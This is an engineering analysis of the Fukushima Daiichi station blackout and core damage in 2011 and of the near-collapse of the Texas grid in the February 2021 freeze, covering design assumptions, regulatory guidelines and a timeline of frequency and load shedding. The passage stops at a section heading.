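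The remaining generator at Unit 6 kept running because everything it needed was out of the water. It was air-cooled and stood on the ground floor of a separate building, on the higher ground at 13 metres. Some of Unit 6's switchgear also stayed dry. TEPCO had added the three air-cooled generators in the 1990s to prepare for severe accidents. It chose air cooling, which later saved Units 5 and 6, because the seawater system had no capacity left.

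If each of the 12 running generators had failed independently with a probability of one in 100, the chance of losing at least 11 would have been roughly one in a billion trillion. The IAEA concludes that the design formally met the requirement to withstand a single failure, but that nobody had comprehensively evaluated common causes of failure. Such an evaluation could have revealed how many of the generators depended on basements staying dry.

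Batteries were designed to supply direct current (DC) to gauges, control circuits and some valves for eight to ten hours if alternating current (AC) failed. But the batteries of Units 1, 2 and 4 were also in basements, and the flood disabled them within minutes of disabling the generators. Unit 3's batteries were on a mezzanine half a floor higher and survived, so its operators had working instruments for more than a day, while the operators of Units 1 and 2 had to guess the water level in their reactors.

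Reconnecting the grid would not have restored power at once, because the water had reached all the main high-voltage switchgear in Units 1 to 5, leaving almost no way to distribute electricity. Plants elsewhere had plans for a station blackout, but those plans relied on batteries, which Units 1, 2 and 4 had also lost.

### The guideline on long blackouts

Nuclear engineers had known about the danger of station blackouts for decades. A draft American study from 1987, which the IAEA cites, found that blackouts accounted for nearly half of the estimated frequency of core damage at some plants. The NRC requires American plants to be able to keep the core cool during a blackout of a specified duration.

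Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the country's safety guidelines, required much less. The Japan Times' *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011) quotes Guideline 27, from 1990, which asked designers to provide for a "short-term" loss of AC power. A note to the guideline said that "no particular considerations are necessary against a long-term total AC power loss". The commission reasoned that workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the emergency generators.

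That assumption is fair if lightning brings down a line or one diesel generator fails to start, but poor if an external event damages the lines and the generators together and covers the roads with debris. At Fukushima Daiichi, the first power line was not restored until 18 March, and Units 1 to 3 did not have grid power again until 20 to 22 March.

In 1992 one of the commission's working groups discussed revising the rule, and the secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why they need not prepare for blackouts longer than 30 minutes. The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) reports that TEPCO replied by pointing to the reliability of emergency power supplies, and that the commission adopted TEPCO's text. Haruki Madarame, the commission's chairman when the documents came to light, apologised for letting power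 companies help draft the guideline.

The guideline was not legally binding, as a spokesman for the commission stressed after the accident. But Japanese officials told the NRC that companies followed such guides as if they were requirements.

A stricter blackout rule might still not have been enough. The rules that other countries adopted typically required plants to cope for four to eight hours, based on battery life, and did not cover the loss of the batteries themselves. An American-style rule would have required TEPCO to plan for a long blackout, but not necessarily to move any batteries out of basements.

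TEPCO's manuals for severe accidents considered only causes inside the plant, and they assumed that operators could read their instruments and work the controls. On the evening of 11 March, the operators of Units 1 and 2 searched these manuals by torchlight and found no procedure for a loss of all AC and DC power.

### Unit 1: core damage within about four hours

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which cool a reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of cold water, turns back into water and flows down into the reactor by gravity. Each condenser could work for hours on the water in its tank, as long as its valves were open.

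Before the tsunami, the operators had been opening and closing a valve on one condenser to keep the reactor from cooling faster than 55 °C an hour, the limit in their procedures. Both condensers happened to be off when the water came. The flood then cut power to a circuit that detected broken pipes. Engineers had designed this circuit to fail safe, so that if it lost power, it would signal all the condenser valves to close, as it would for a real leak. Two of the valves were inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, where nobody could reach them. These two apparently still had enough AC power to close most of the way.

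Closing the valves would have kept radioactive steam inside if a pipe had broken, but in the blackout it removed the reactor's main remaining source of cooling. Inspectors later found one condenser's tank 65% full, compared with 80% normally, which suggests that the condenser had provided little cooling after the flood.

The operators could not see any of this because their instruments had lost power, and they at first assumed the condenser was working. At 18:18, after some battery power returned, they opened two valves outside the containment and saw steam. They closed one seven minutes later, for reasons that remain unclear, and by 18:30 they were convinced the condenser had failed. The emergency response centre, in another building on the site, did not fully understand this until about 23:50.

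In computer simulations, core damage at Unit 1 began at around 18:45, four hours after the earthquake. By that estimate, the people directing the response still thought Unit 1 had cooling for about five hours after its fuel had begun to fail. They were paying more attention to Unit 2, where they could not confirm that the cooling system was running.

The remaining option was to pump in water through the fire protection system, with a diesel pump or a fire engine. Such pumps work only against low pressure, so the operators first had to let steam out of the reactor through its relief valves. They asked the emergency centre for batteries to open the valves, but the person who took the request did not realise it was urgent. The pressure eventually fell by itself, probably because something in the reactor had broken. Fire engines began injecting fresh water at 05:46 on 12 March, 15 hours after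 the earthquake. By then, according to the simulations, molten fuel had probably burned through the bottom of the reactor vessel.

Pressure was also building in the containment, and it reached nearly twice the design pressure before workers could vent it to prevent a rupture. The procedure called for opening valves from the control room. Without power, the operators had to work out from drawings which valves they could turn by hand, then send three teams of two into a dark, radioactive building. Only the first team finished its task. Venting began at 14:30 on 12 March, after workers found a compressor to open a large valve remotely.

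### Unit 3: about a day and a half

Unit 3's batteries let its operators start and control a cooling system that uses the reactor's steam to drive a pump. They saved power by switching off whatever they did not need. The system ran for about 20 hours, then stopped at 11:36 on 12 March for unknown reasons, and the operators could not restart it. An hour later a larger steam-driven pump started automatically.

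By that evening the water gauge had lost power and the reactor pressure had fallen so low that the operators feared the pump's turbine might break. They stopped the turbine at 02:45 on 13 March, planning to open the relief valves and switch to the diesel fire pump. But the relief valves did not open, probably because the batteries were nearly empty, and the operators could not restart the turbine.

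Yoshida learned more than an hour later that the pump had stopped, and even then he first believed it had stopped automatically, because someone in the noisy emergency centre had misheard the Japanese word for "manually". Staff then took batteries out of their own cars. Collecting them took almost two hours, and connecting them took another hour. Fresh water began to flow at 09:25, after more than six hours without cooling, and by then the core was probably damaged.

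The National Research Council criticises the operators for turning off a working pump before they had a replacement ready. It also doubts that their plan would have succeeded even with the valves open, since the fire pump was probably too weak for the rapidly rising pressure. A Japanese government investigation committee, set up in May 2011, said that faster action might have slowed the damage, but that too much was uncertain to say it would have prevented it.

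### Unit 2: about three days

Unit 2 lost AC and DC power, as Unit 1 did, but its cooling continued for nearly three days. The operators had restarted a steam-driven pump like Unit 3's just before the power failed. Its valves were open, and they stayed open because the flood seems to have cut the power that moved them before the control circuit could signal them to close. Almost the same failure had disabled Unit 1's condenser. The outcomes differed because of the order in which particular circuits lost power, which no one had planned.

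The pump ran with no one controlling it. The IAEA suggests that it regulated itself because, when the reactor became too full, water entered the steam pipe and slowed the turbine, which reduced the pump's flow. Seawater in the basement may also have helped cool the pool of water that received the exhaust steam.

In principle, the operators had three days to prepare a replacement for the pump in Unit 2. But Unit 2 shared fire engines, staff and a single pit of seawater with Units 1 and 3, and an explosion at Unit 3 halted work at 11:01 on 14 March. The pump failed at about 13:30. Someone had supplied 2-volt batteries instead of 12-volt ones, so staff had to use car batteries again. When workers opened a relief valve that evening, much of the remaining water escaped as steam, exposing the core before the fire engines could refill the reactor. The National Research Council estimates that the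 core was damaged between 75 and 85 hours after the earthquake. The operators apparently never succeeded in venting the containment.

### The hydrogen explosions

Nuclear fuel sits in tubes of zirconium alloy. If the tubes get hot enough, the metal takes oxygen from the surrounding steam and releases hydrogen:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up, and above roughly 1,200 °C it can sustain itself. Simulations suggest that Unit 1 produced about 900 kilograms of hydrogen. The gas leaked out of the containment, perhaps because the high pressure had stretched the bolts on its lid, and collected in the upper part of the reactor building. It exploded at 15:36 on 12 March, a day after the tsunami, but the source of the spark is unknown.

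The explosion at Unit 1 injured five workers and damaged cables that others had laid to restore power. The one at Unit 3 injured 11 and destroyed hoses and a fire engine that was pumping water into the reactor. At 06:14 on 15 March the Unit 4 building exploded, even though its reactor contained no fuel. Investigators at first feared that spent fuel in its storage pool had boiled dry, but the hydrogen appears to have come from Unit 3 through connected ventilation pipes. Unit 2 had no explosion, possibly because the blast at Unit 1 had knocked a panel out of Unit 2's wall and let the hydrogen escape.

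The reactors therefore failed partly because of one another. A safety analysis that treats each unit separately would leave out these effects, and TEPCO's staffing plan assumed that operators from one unit could help at another. But sharing was an advantage at Units 5 and 6. Workers connected Unit 5 to the surviving generator at Unit 6, using a cable that TEPCO had put in place beforehand as part of its accident plans, and Unit 5 had power by about 05:00 on 12 March. Both reactors reached cold shutdown, with the cooling water below boiling point, on 20 March.

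### The neighbouring plants

Three other nuclear plants on the same coast also had running reactors when the earthquake and tsunami struck, and all three avoided core damage. The figures below come mainly from the National Research Council, but the generator counts for Fukushima Daini and Tokai Daini come from Synolakis and Kânoğlu, whose count for Onagawa differs from the council's.

| Plant | Wave height | Main site level | Surviving grid lines | Surviving diesel generators |
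|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13 m | 14.8 m | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 in operation |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 13 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) | 0 of 7 | 1 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 9 m | 12 m | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.4 m | 8 m | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Onagawa was the closest of the four plants to the epicentre, and the wave there was about as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi. The main site stayed dry, but water entered the basement of one reactor building and flooded cooling pumps, which stopped two generators. All three reactors nevertheless reached cold shutdown by the next morning.

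Tohoku Electric, which owns Onagawa, had chosen the site level around the time TEPCO was building on lowered ground at Fukushima. Its early survey of historical records and local accounts suggested a tsunami of only about 3 metres, almost the same as TEPCO's figure. In 1968 the company set up a committee that included specialists in civil engineering and geophysics, and it settled on a site level of about 15 metres. Later accounts largely credit Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, who knew of the Jogan tsunami of 869 and insisted on the higher ground.

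The committee thus treated the 3-metre figure as weak evidence and added nearly 12 metres to it. TEPCO also built almost 7 metres above its estimate, so the two companies differed in how much margin they thought a short record required. Onagawa's planners had more reason to worry, because enormous tsunamis had hit the coast just to the north in 1896 and 1933. Even with their larger margin, the site was less than a metre above the highest water after the earthquake lowered the ground in the area by about a metre.

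Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, is the closest comparison because TEPCO owned both plants and presumably trained their operators in the same way. TEPCO had estimated a tsunami of about 5 metres there, and the wave far exceeded that too. Most of the site was high enough to escape the worst flooding, but TEPCO's *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami arrived in Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) shows that water ran up to 14 or 15 metres beside Unit 1 and stood 2 to 3 metres deep there. The flood disabled the seawater pumps of three of the four reactors.

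But one power line and the batteries at Fukushima Daini still worked. The operators could read their instruments, lower the reactor pressure in time and switch to low-pressure pumps without interrupting cooling. Meanwhile, workers replaced flooded motors and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable, partly by hand, within about a day and a half. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by the morning of 15 March. The National Research Council calls the contrast with Daiichi a "cliff edge" in the ability to manage an accident, because the existing procedures were adequate with some power but nearly useless without any. The line's survival was partly luck, since the earthquake had cut two others and a fourth was down for maintenance.

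At Tokai Daini, further south, the owner had recently raised the wall around the seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. The wave reached 5.4 metres and would have topped the old wall. Because workers had not finished sealing part of the enclosure, water still got in and disabled a pump that cooled one of the three generators. The other two powered the plant until the grid returned on 13 March.

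The tsunami stayed just below the owners' latest estimates at Onagawa and Tokai Daini but far exceeded them at both Fukushima plants. Four plants are too few to separate the effects of site height, grid connections and luck, but Fukushima Daini shows that a reactor can survive a tsunami higher than expected if some power remains.

### The human cost

The earthquake and tsunami killed about 15,900 people in Japan and left another 2,600 missing, according to the National Research Council. Nearly all of these deaths were unrelated to the nuclear plants. The earthquake and tsunami killed two workers at Fukushima Daiichi and one at Fukushima Daini.

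Nobody died of acute radiation sickness. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted, for compensation purposes, that a worker's death from lung cancer was linked to radiation at the plant. Compensation requires less proof than a scientific finding. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to the health of Fukushima residents that it could attribute directly to radiation exposure.

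The evacuation did much more measurable harm. On the evening of 11 March, the governor of Fukushima Prefecture told residents within 2 kilometres of the plant to leave. The national government extended the zone to 3 kilometres half an hour later, to 10 kilometres the next morning and to 20 kilometres that evening, less than 22 hours after the first order. Some people had to move several times. Dozens of patients from hospitals and care homes near the plant died during the move or soon afterwards, some after long journeys without proper medical care. At the peak in 2012, about 165,000 people from the prefecture were living away from home.

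Local authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed about 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, including deaths from exhaustion, interrupted treatment and suicide. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed about 1,600 people there. The count of 2,300 does not separate deaths caused by the nuclear evacuation from those caused by other hardships, such as losing a home to the sea. But neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed about six times as many people, has recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from the aftermath, which suggests that the long evacuation caused many of those in Fukushima.

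## What cold was the Texas grid prepared for?

The implicit design basis of the Texas grid in February 2021 was a set of assumptions about how high demand would rise in a cold winter, how many power plants would keep running, and whether natural gas would keep reaching them. Freezes in 1989 and 2011 had cast doubt on all three. After each freeze, investigators recommended better protection, but no government required owners to install it.

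### Who runs the grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves about 90% of the state's electricity demand. It runs the wholesale market, directs the output of more than 700 generating units and orders load shedding when supply falls short, but it owns no power plants or lines. The Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees ERCOT and makes rules for electricity companies, while another state agency, the Railroad Commission, regulates gas production. Nationally, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for large plants and transmission lines, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

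Most of the United States is on either the eastern or the western grid, but ERCOT's grid is separate. Texas utilities kept it that way largely to avoid federal control. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave federal regulators authority over wholesale electricity sales between states, so it didn't cover utilities that traded only within Texas. FERC still does not regulate ERCOT's wholesale prices, although Congress gave it authority over reliability there in 2005.

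This separation limits how much help Texas can get in an emergency. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), ERCOT has two links to the eastern grid and two to Mexico, which together can import at most 1,220 megawatts (MW). That is less than 2% of its record winter demand. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid to the north, has 193 lines to one neighbour alone, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO).

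### The assessment for winter 2020–21

ERCOT's Seasonal Assessment of Resource Adequacy is the closest thing the grid had to a written design basis. It compares ERCOT's expected generating capacity with several levels of demand and plant outages. ERCOT introduced it after the 2011 freeze, according to Quanta Technology's *Report on Extreme Weather Preparedness Best Practices* (2012), a study for the state regulator. In a statement carried by San Marcos Corridor News' *ERCOT Analyzes Electric Supply For Upcoming Fall And Winter Seasons* (2020), ERCOT anticipated enough capacity for the coming winter. The final assessment, released on 5 November, listed nearly 83,000 MW of capacity (S&P Global, 2020).

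According to the assessment's figures, which FERC and NERC reproduce, ERCOT expected demand to peak at 57,699 MW in normal weather, with an even chance that the peak would be higher. ERCOT had lowered this forecast by 7% from the previous winter's 62,257 MW (NERC, *Winter Reliability Assessment*, 2020). On paper, the grid had 49.8% more capacity than it needed, compared with NERC's reference level of 13.8%.

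The extreme forecast was 67,208 MW, which FERC and NERC say had a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. That is a return period of ten years, so the chance of at least one such winter in a decade is about 65%. Ten years is short for a system that heats most Texan homes. Still, a grid has less reason than a nuclear plant to prepare for a 10,000-year event, because brief load shedding does far less harm than a meltdown.

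ERCOT's most severe scenario combined this demand with 13,953 MW of plant outages, the 95th percentile of its estimates. With 82,513 MW of capacity, that left

82,513 − 67,208 − 13,953 = 1,352 MW.

ERCOT used 2,300 MW as the level below which it might have to declare an emergency, so its own worst case indicated an emergency but not load shedding.

That scenario also assumed an ordinary amount of wind power. ERCOT had about 25,000 MW of wind turbines, with more on the way, and sensibly counted on only 7,070 MW from them at the winter peak. In a separate low-wind scenario, it cut this by 5,279 MW but kept demand normal. FERC and NERC point out that ERCOT never combined low wind with extreme demand and extreme outages. Doing so would have turned the 1,352 MW surplus into a shortage of 3,927 MW. MISO, by contrast, published a scenario for the same winter with a shortage of 5,591 MW.

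ERCOT did not intend its scenarios as predictions or attach probabilities to them. Still, treating low wind separately made the grid look safer than it was, because one winter storm can raise demand, freeze power plants and coat turbine blades with ice.

| | Expected case | Extreme case | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 57,699 MW | 67,208 MW | 69,871 MW recorded |
| Peak demand without load shedding | | | 76,819 MW (estimate) |
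| Plants out of service | 8,616 MW | 13,953 MW | About 34,000 MW (average over two days) |

Without load shedding, demand would have been about 9,600 MW above ERCOT's extreme case. Outages were about 20,000 MW above it, so roughly two-thirds of the error came from underestimating outages. The comparison is approximate because the 34,000 MW of outages includes wind turbines, which ERCOT's assessment treated separately.

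ERCOT based its typical outage figure on weekday mornings in the three previous winters, none of which had a freeze severe enough to make ERCOT cut off customers. Even its extreme figure was slightly below the 14,702 MW that had failed at the worst moment in 2011, when the grid was smaller. According to Zarnikau in *Vulnerabilities in the Texas Electricity Market*, ERCOT's staff used the 2011 freeze as their severe winter scenario. They planned for the demand such a freeze would cause, but for slightly fewer outages than in 2011.

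ERCOT raised its most extreme demand forecast for the following winter to 72,772 MW. S&P Global (2021) noted that this was still about 4,000 MW below the estimated demand in February 2021.

### How cold a plant could get

Power plants in the northern United States are usually inside buildings, where heat from the boilers keeps pipes from freezing. Many southern plants are in the open so that they do not overheat in summer. They rely on insulation, windbreaks and heating cables along the pipes, but these work only down to a certain temperature. No rule in force in Texas in February 2021 specified what that temperature should be, and FERC and NERC found that many owners did not know the figure for their own plants.

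Where owners did state a minimum temperature, it was often wrong. Across Texas and neighbouring areas hit by the 2021 freeze, 81% of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the plant's stated minimum. In nuclear-plant terms, these units had a negative margin because they failed before conditions reached their design basis.

Poor maintenance can cause this. FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) describes a generating unit that failed in the 2011 freeze because its hydraulic oil was too cold. Staff had unplugged the oil heaters in the summer of 2009 to prevent overheating, and nobody had plugged them back in.

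### The assumption that gas would keep flowing

Gas-fired plants made up 52% of ERCOT's generating capacity. The wells that supply them also bring up water, which can freeze and block the flow. In 2011, some producers had protected their equipment only for temperatures a few degrees below freezing. Wells and pipelines also use electric pumps and compressors, so load shedding can reduce the gas supply and force more plants to stop. In 2011, power cuts contributed to more than a quarter of the gas production lost in two major Texas basins.

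Many plants also had contracts that let pipeline companies interrupt their gas supply. Homes take priority in a shortage, partly because workers have to visit each one to restore service. In February 1989, the state regulator's staff published a warning that a severe winter could cut off gas to power plants, according to Zarnikau, who headed its electricity division that year. This happened that December. Many plants kept running by switching to fuel oil, but fewer could do so by 2021.

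Planners had some evidence that gas was a minor problem. In 2011, fuel shortages accounted for only 1,282 MW of lost capacity over five days. FERC and NERC recommended that utilities find out which gas facilities needed protection from load shedding, but left most of the problem for further study. After a widespread freeze in 2014, NERC recommended that winter assessments include scenarios in which gas-fired plants were lost. ERCOT's scenarios for 2020–21 varied demand, wind and total outages, but included no separate case for a failure of the gas supply.

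### The freezes of 1989 and 2011

On 23 December 1989, the temperature in Dallas fell to −18 °C and ERCOT ordered system-wide rolling blackouts for the first time. Plant failures had removed capacity equal to 31% of peak demand. Frozen instruments caused most of this loss, but fish also clogged the cooling-water intakes of six units.

The state regulator investigated and recommended better winter protection. In its November 1990 report, which the blog Texas Vox quotes, the regulator said that "only direct experience with another deep freeze" would show whether the utilities' repairs were sufficient. The recommendations were voluntary, and plant owners gradually stopped following them.

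The next severe test came in February 2011. The temperature in Dallas fell only to about −11 °C, but 193 generating units failed or lost output within two days. Including plants already shut for maintenance, about a third of ERCOT's fleet was unavailable at the worst point, and 3.2 million customers lost power in rolling blackouts. Of the units that had failed in 1989, 43 were still in service, and 26 of them had problems again. ERCOT had entered that winter with a reserve margin of 57%, but FERC and NERC found that the calculation ignored whether the plants could run in severe cold. The 49.8% margin for 2020–21 had the same weakness.

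FERC and NERC made 26 recommendations for the electricity industry. They advised plant owners to find out each unit's actual temperature limit, inspect insulation and heating cables before every winter, and train staff. They advised grid operators to collect those limits and, when a freeze approached, count only on plants that could handle the forecast temperature. They also recommended that Texas and its neighbours consider making winter plans compulsory, with penalties for owners who ignored them.

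The inquiry recommended designing new plants and major modifications for the lowest temperature on record at the nearest city, with an allowance for wind. This is the older nuclear approach of designing for the worst known event. But for winter planning, the inquiry suggested 2011 conditions as a possible extreme scenario, even though 1989 had been colder.

Zarnikau calls the use of 2011 as the severe case inappropriate. He describes that freeze as relatively mild and notes that the 1989 freeze was much closer to the one in 2021. Austin had the same low in both years, while in 1989 Dallas was about half a degree warmer and Houston about three degrees colder. He criticizes ERCOT's staff, but they were following a federal recommendation. A planner who used 1989 instead would still have had to estimate how a larger population with more electric heating would behave in that weather.

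### Why protection stayed voluntary

In 2011 no state or national standard directly required power plants to prepare for winter. Texas passed a law that June requiring companies to file emergency plans and the regulator to review them, but the state's rule on those plans did not specify how severe the weather might be. Quanta Technology reviewed 119 detailed plans and found that many covered fires, chemical spills and bomb threats but not how to keep generating power in extreme weather. About 47% had some kind of cold-weather checklist. The regulator had no authority to punish owners who failed to carry out their plans.

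ERCOT started inspecting plants in the winter of 2011–12 and, with NERC's regional body, usually visited 75 to 80 generating units a year. The inspectors could check whether an owner had followed its plan but found it hard to judge whether the plan was good enough. Fewer plants lost output to frozen instruments in the years before 2021, which suggests that the visits helped in ordinary winters. In late 2020 the inspections were remote because of the pandemic. Seven companies reported that work on 18 gas-fired units was unfinished, some of it not due to be done until 23 December. When the freeze came, 26 units in ERCOT had no winter plan at all. FERC did not approve the first national standard requiring such plans until August 2021.

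### Paying for protection against rare cold

Texas relied on market prices to persuade owners to protect their plants. ERCOT has an energy-only market, in which owners earn money by selling electricity and receive no separate payment for keeping capacity available. Prices rise steeply in a shortage, up to a cap that was $3,000 per megawatt-hour in 2011, $4,500 by August 2012 and $9,000 by 2021. An owner that had promised to supply power would also have to buy replacement electricity at the shortage price if its plant failed. Quanta Technology argued that these incentives were powerful and that the regulator should weigh them before adding stricter rules.

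Whether protection against cold pays for itself depends heavily on how often severe freezes come. Suppose protecting a 100 MW plant costs $500,000 a year, and each freeze lets the plant sell power for 24 hours at $3,000 per megawatt-hour, earning $7.2 million before fuel costs. With a freeze every ten years, the owner earns an average of $720,000 a year, which more than covers the protection. If freezes come 22 years apart, roughly the gap between 1989 and 2011, the average falls to about $330,000 and the owner loses money. At the later price cap of $9,000, protection would pay for itself in both cases.

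Many plants still failed in 2021 with the higher cap in force. Owners have to pay for protection every year, but the income from it may not arrive for decades. That income also depends on other plants failing. If every owner prepared well, prices might never reach the cap, and nobody would recover the cost through high prices. Owners also bear only a small part of the harm from a blackout. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whom FERC and NERC cite, estimated that the 2021 outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion.

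A better engineering argument against some forms of protection is Quanta Technology's warning that permanent changes to help a plant in the cold could make it less reliable in the heat of summer, when Texas demand is usually highest. It advised owners to consider temporary measures, such as windbreaks and portable heaters. The summer risk is a reason not to enclose every Texas plant the way one in Minnesota would be, but it hardly applies to inspecting heating cables. Quanta Technology rated training staff, identifying vulnerable equipment and checking temperature limits as the most cost-effective measures. It also suggested that an enforceable standard might finally get owners to apply them.

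### Four freezes in ten years

FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation of preliminary findings, lists four freezes that endangered American grids within a decade and compares their generation losses. The figures cover different regions and do not all measure the same thing. The last column gives the final report's figures for the worst moment.

| Freeze | Generation lost, preliminary list | Region | Lost at the worst moment |
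|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 29,700 MW | ERCOT | 14,702 MW |
| January 2014 | 19,500 MW | Texas, central and eastern United States | 9,800 MW (south-east only) |
| January 2018 | 15,800 MW | South-central United States | 15,600 MW |
| February 2021 | 61,800 MW | ERCOT, SPP and southern MISO | 61,305 MW |

The loss of generating capacity at the worst moment of the 2021 freeze was about four times that at the worst moment in 2011, though the 2021 figure covers three grid areas instead of one. Comparing the 2021 figure of 61,800 MW with the 2011 figure of 29,700 MW gives a ratio of only about two, because the 2011 figure counts every unit that failed over two days, including units that were back in service before others stopped. Within ERCOT alone, the share of generating capacity out of service rose from about a third in 2011 to nearly half in 2021.

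## How did the February 2021 freeze nearly collapse the Texas grid?

Early on 15 February 2021, power plants in Texas were failing faster than ERCOT, the grid operator, could reduce demand. For 4 minutes and 23 seconds, the grid's frequency was so low that many of the remaining generators would have disconnected automatically if it had stayed there for nine minutes. ERCOT prevented a total blackout by cutting power to millions of customers, many of whom then went without heat for days.

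### Why frequency falls when power runs short

The alternating current on North American grids completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Most of it comes from heavy generators that turn in step with one another, often at 3,600 revolutions a minute, so the frequency reflects their speed. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down.

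For a shortage of ΔP megawatts, the frequency at first falls by

f₀ · ΔP / (2E)

hertz per second. Here f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds (MW·s). The 2 is there because the stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so machines that lose 1% of their energy lose only about 0.5% of their speed.

Suppose a plant producing 1,000 MW fails when E is 200,000 MW·s. The frequency starts to fall at 60 × 1,000 / (2 × 200,000) = 0.15 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would drop from 60 to 59.4 Hz in about four seconds.

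Normally, controls on other turbines respond within seconds by letting in more steam or gas, if those plants have capacity to spare. Electric motors also slow down and draw less power. Operators then start more plants or ask large customers to cut their use. ERCOT aims to have at least 2,300 MW of fast reserves, enough to cover the sudden loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit. Industrial customers can provide up to 60% of these reserves, through relays that cut their supply when the frequency falls to 59.7 Hz.

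If the frequency keeps falling, other relays disconnect ordinary customers. Relays eventually disconnect the generators too, because running too slowly can damage a turbine through vibration and heat. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) gives ERCOT's settings for both kinds of disconnection.

| Frequency | Customers cut off automatically (minimum, in total) | Shortest delay before a generator may disconnect |
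|---|---|---|
| 59.4 Hz | None | 9 minutes |
| 59.3 Hz | 5% | 9 minutes |
| 58.9 Hz | 15% | 9 minutes |
| 58.5 Hz | 25% | 9 minutes |
| 58.4 Hz | 25% | 30 seconds |
| 58.0 Hz | 25% | 2 seconds |
| 57.5 Hz | 25% | No delay |

### The night of 15 February

Demand reached a record at about 20:00 on 14 February, then eased. At 21:58 ERCOT cancelled a warning about a shortage of reserves, but around 22:00 plants began to fail much faster. Within three hours the grid lost about 6,000 MW, more than half of it because equipment froze. FERC and NERC reconstructed what followed in their inquiry.

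| Time | Frequency | Total load shedding ordered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:15 | 59.958 Hz | None | Reserves were below 2,300 MW, and ERCOT declared an emergency |
| 01:07 | 59.868 Hz | None | ERCOT moved to the second emergency level |
| 01:20 | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW | ERCOT moved to the third level and began load shedding |
| 01:26 | 60.001 Hz | 1,000 MW | The frequency briefly recovered |
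| 01:45 | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW | More generators were failing |
| 01:50 | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW | Five generators had taken away 1,712 MW in about five minutes |
| 01:51 | Below 59.4 Hz | 5,000 MW | The nine-minute timers started |
| 01:54 | 59.304 Hz | 5,000 MW | The frequency reached its lowest point |
| 01:55 | 59.401 Hz | 8,500 MW | The frequency rose above the trip level |
| 01:57 | 59.689 Hz | 8,500 MW | Seven more generators began to fail or reduce output |
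| 02:02 | Above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW | The frequency recovered after a last order at 02:00 |

The timers had 4 minutes and 37 seconds left when the frequency rose above 59.4 Hz.

The grid had plenty of spinning mass that night. It stored between 254,000 and 349,000 MW·s of energy, compared with the 94,000 that ERCOT regards as critical, so a sudden loss of 1,000 MW would have lowered the frequency by only 0.09 to 0.12 Hz in the first second. But the plants still running had almost no spare capacity to replace lost output, so each failure, even a small one, left the grid at a slightly lower frequency. At 01:18, the loss of a unit producing 133 MW, about 0.2% of demand, lowered the frequency by 0.031 Hz.

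Load shedding also took time to work. ERCOT orders transmission companies to disconnect customers, and the companies then choose the circuits and open the switches. At 01:54, four minutes after ERCOT ordered another 3,000 MW of cuts, demand was about 61,600 MW, slightly higher than when it gave the order.

At its lowest, the frequency was 0.004 Hz above the level at which the first automatic load shedding is set to begin. A few relays that were slightly out of adjustment acted anyway and disconnected about 276 MW. The settings left a gap between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, where the timers that disconnect generators run but automatic load shedding does not start. If the frequency had stayed in that gap and operators had done nothing, a large part of the generating fleet could have disconnected without any automatic load shedding first.

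The falling frequency also stopped some plants, even though the timers never ran out. At one 933 MW coal unit, it disturbed the boiler controls until high pressure shut the unit down. FERC and NERC attribute the loss of nearly 4,000 MW of coal and gas generation to low or rapidly changing frequency.

### What a total blackout would have required

If the frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what the plants were producing. If all of it had disconnected at once, with 250,000 MW·s of kinetic energy stored in the spinning generators, the frequency would have begun to fall by about 2 Hz per second. Within about a second, it could have reached 57.5 Hz, where generators may disconnect without delay. Automatic load shedding would have removed at most 25% of demand, or about 15,000 MW, less than the generation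 lost.

This is a rough calculation, since nine minutes is the minimum delay and some relays may have been set to wait longer. FERC and NERC say only that the loss could have caused a total blackout.

Restarting the grid would have been difficult because most power plants need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A few "black start" units can start without outside power. Operators would have had to use these to energise lines to larger plants, reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand balanced, and gradually join the restored areas. ERCOT could not simply have restarted from a neighbouring grid, because it has no alternating-current connection to one.

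ERCOT's 28 black start units all used natural gas as their main fuel. At 01:45, when the frequency was falling fastest, six of them were wholly or partly unavailable, which removed 14% of black start capacity. During the freeze, 82% of the units had a problem at some point. Some large plants also take days to cool before they can restart. That week, ERCOT officials said a total blackout could have lasted for months. FERC and NERC give no estimate, but their figures suggest that a quick restart would have been unlikely.

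### Why the outages lasted for days

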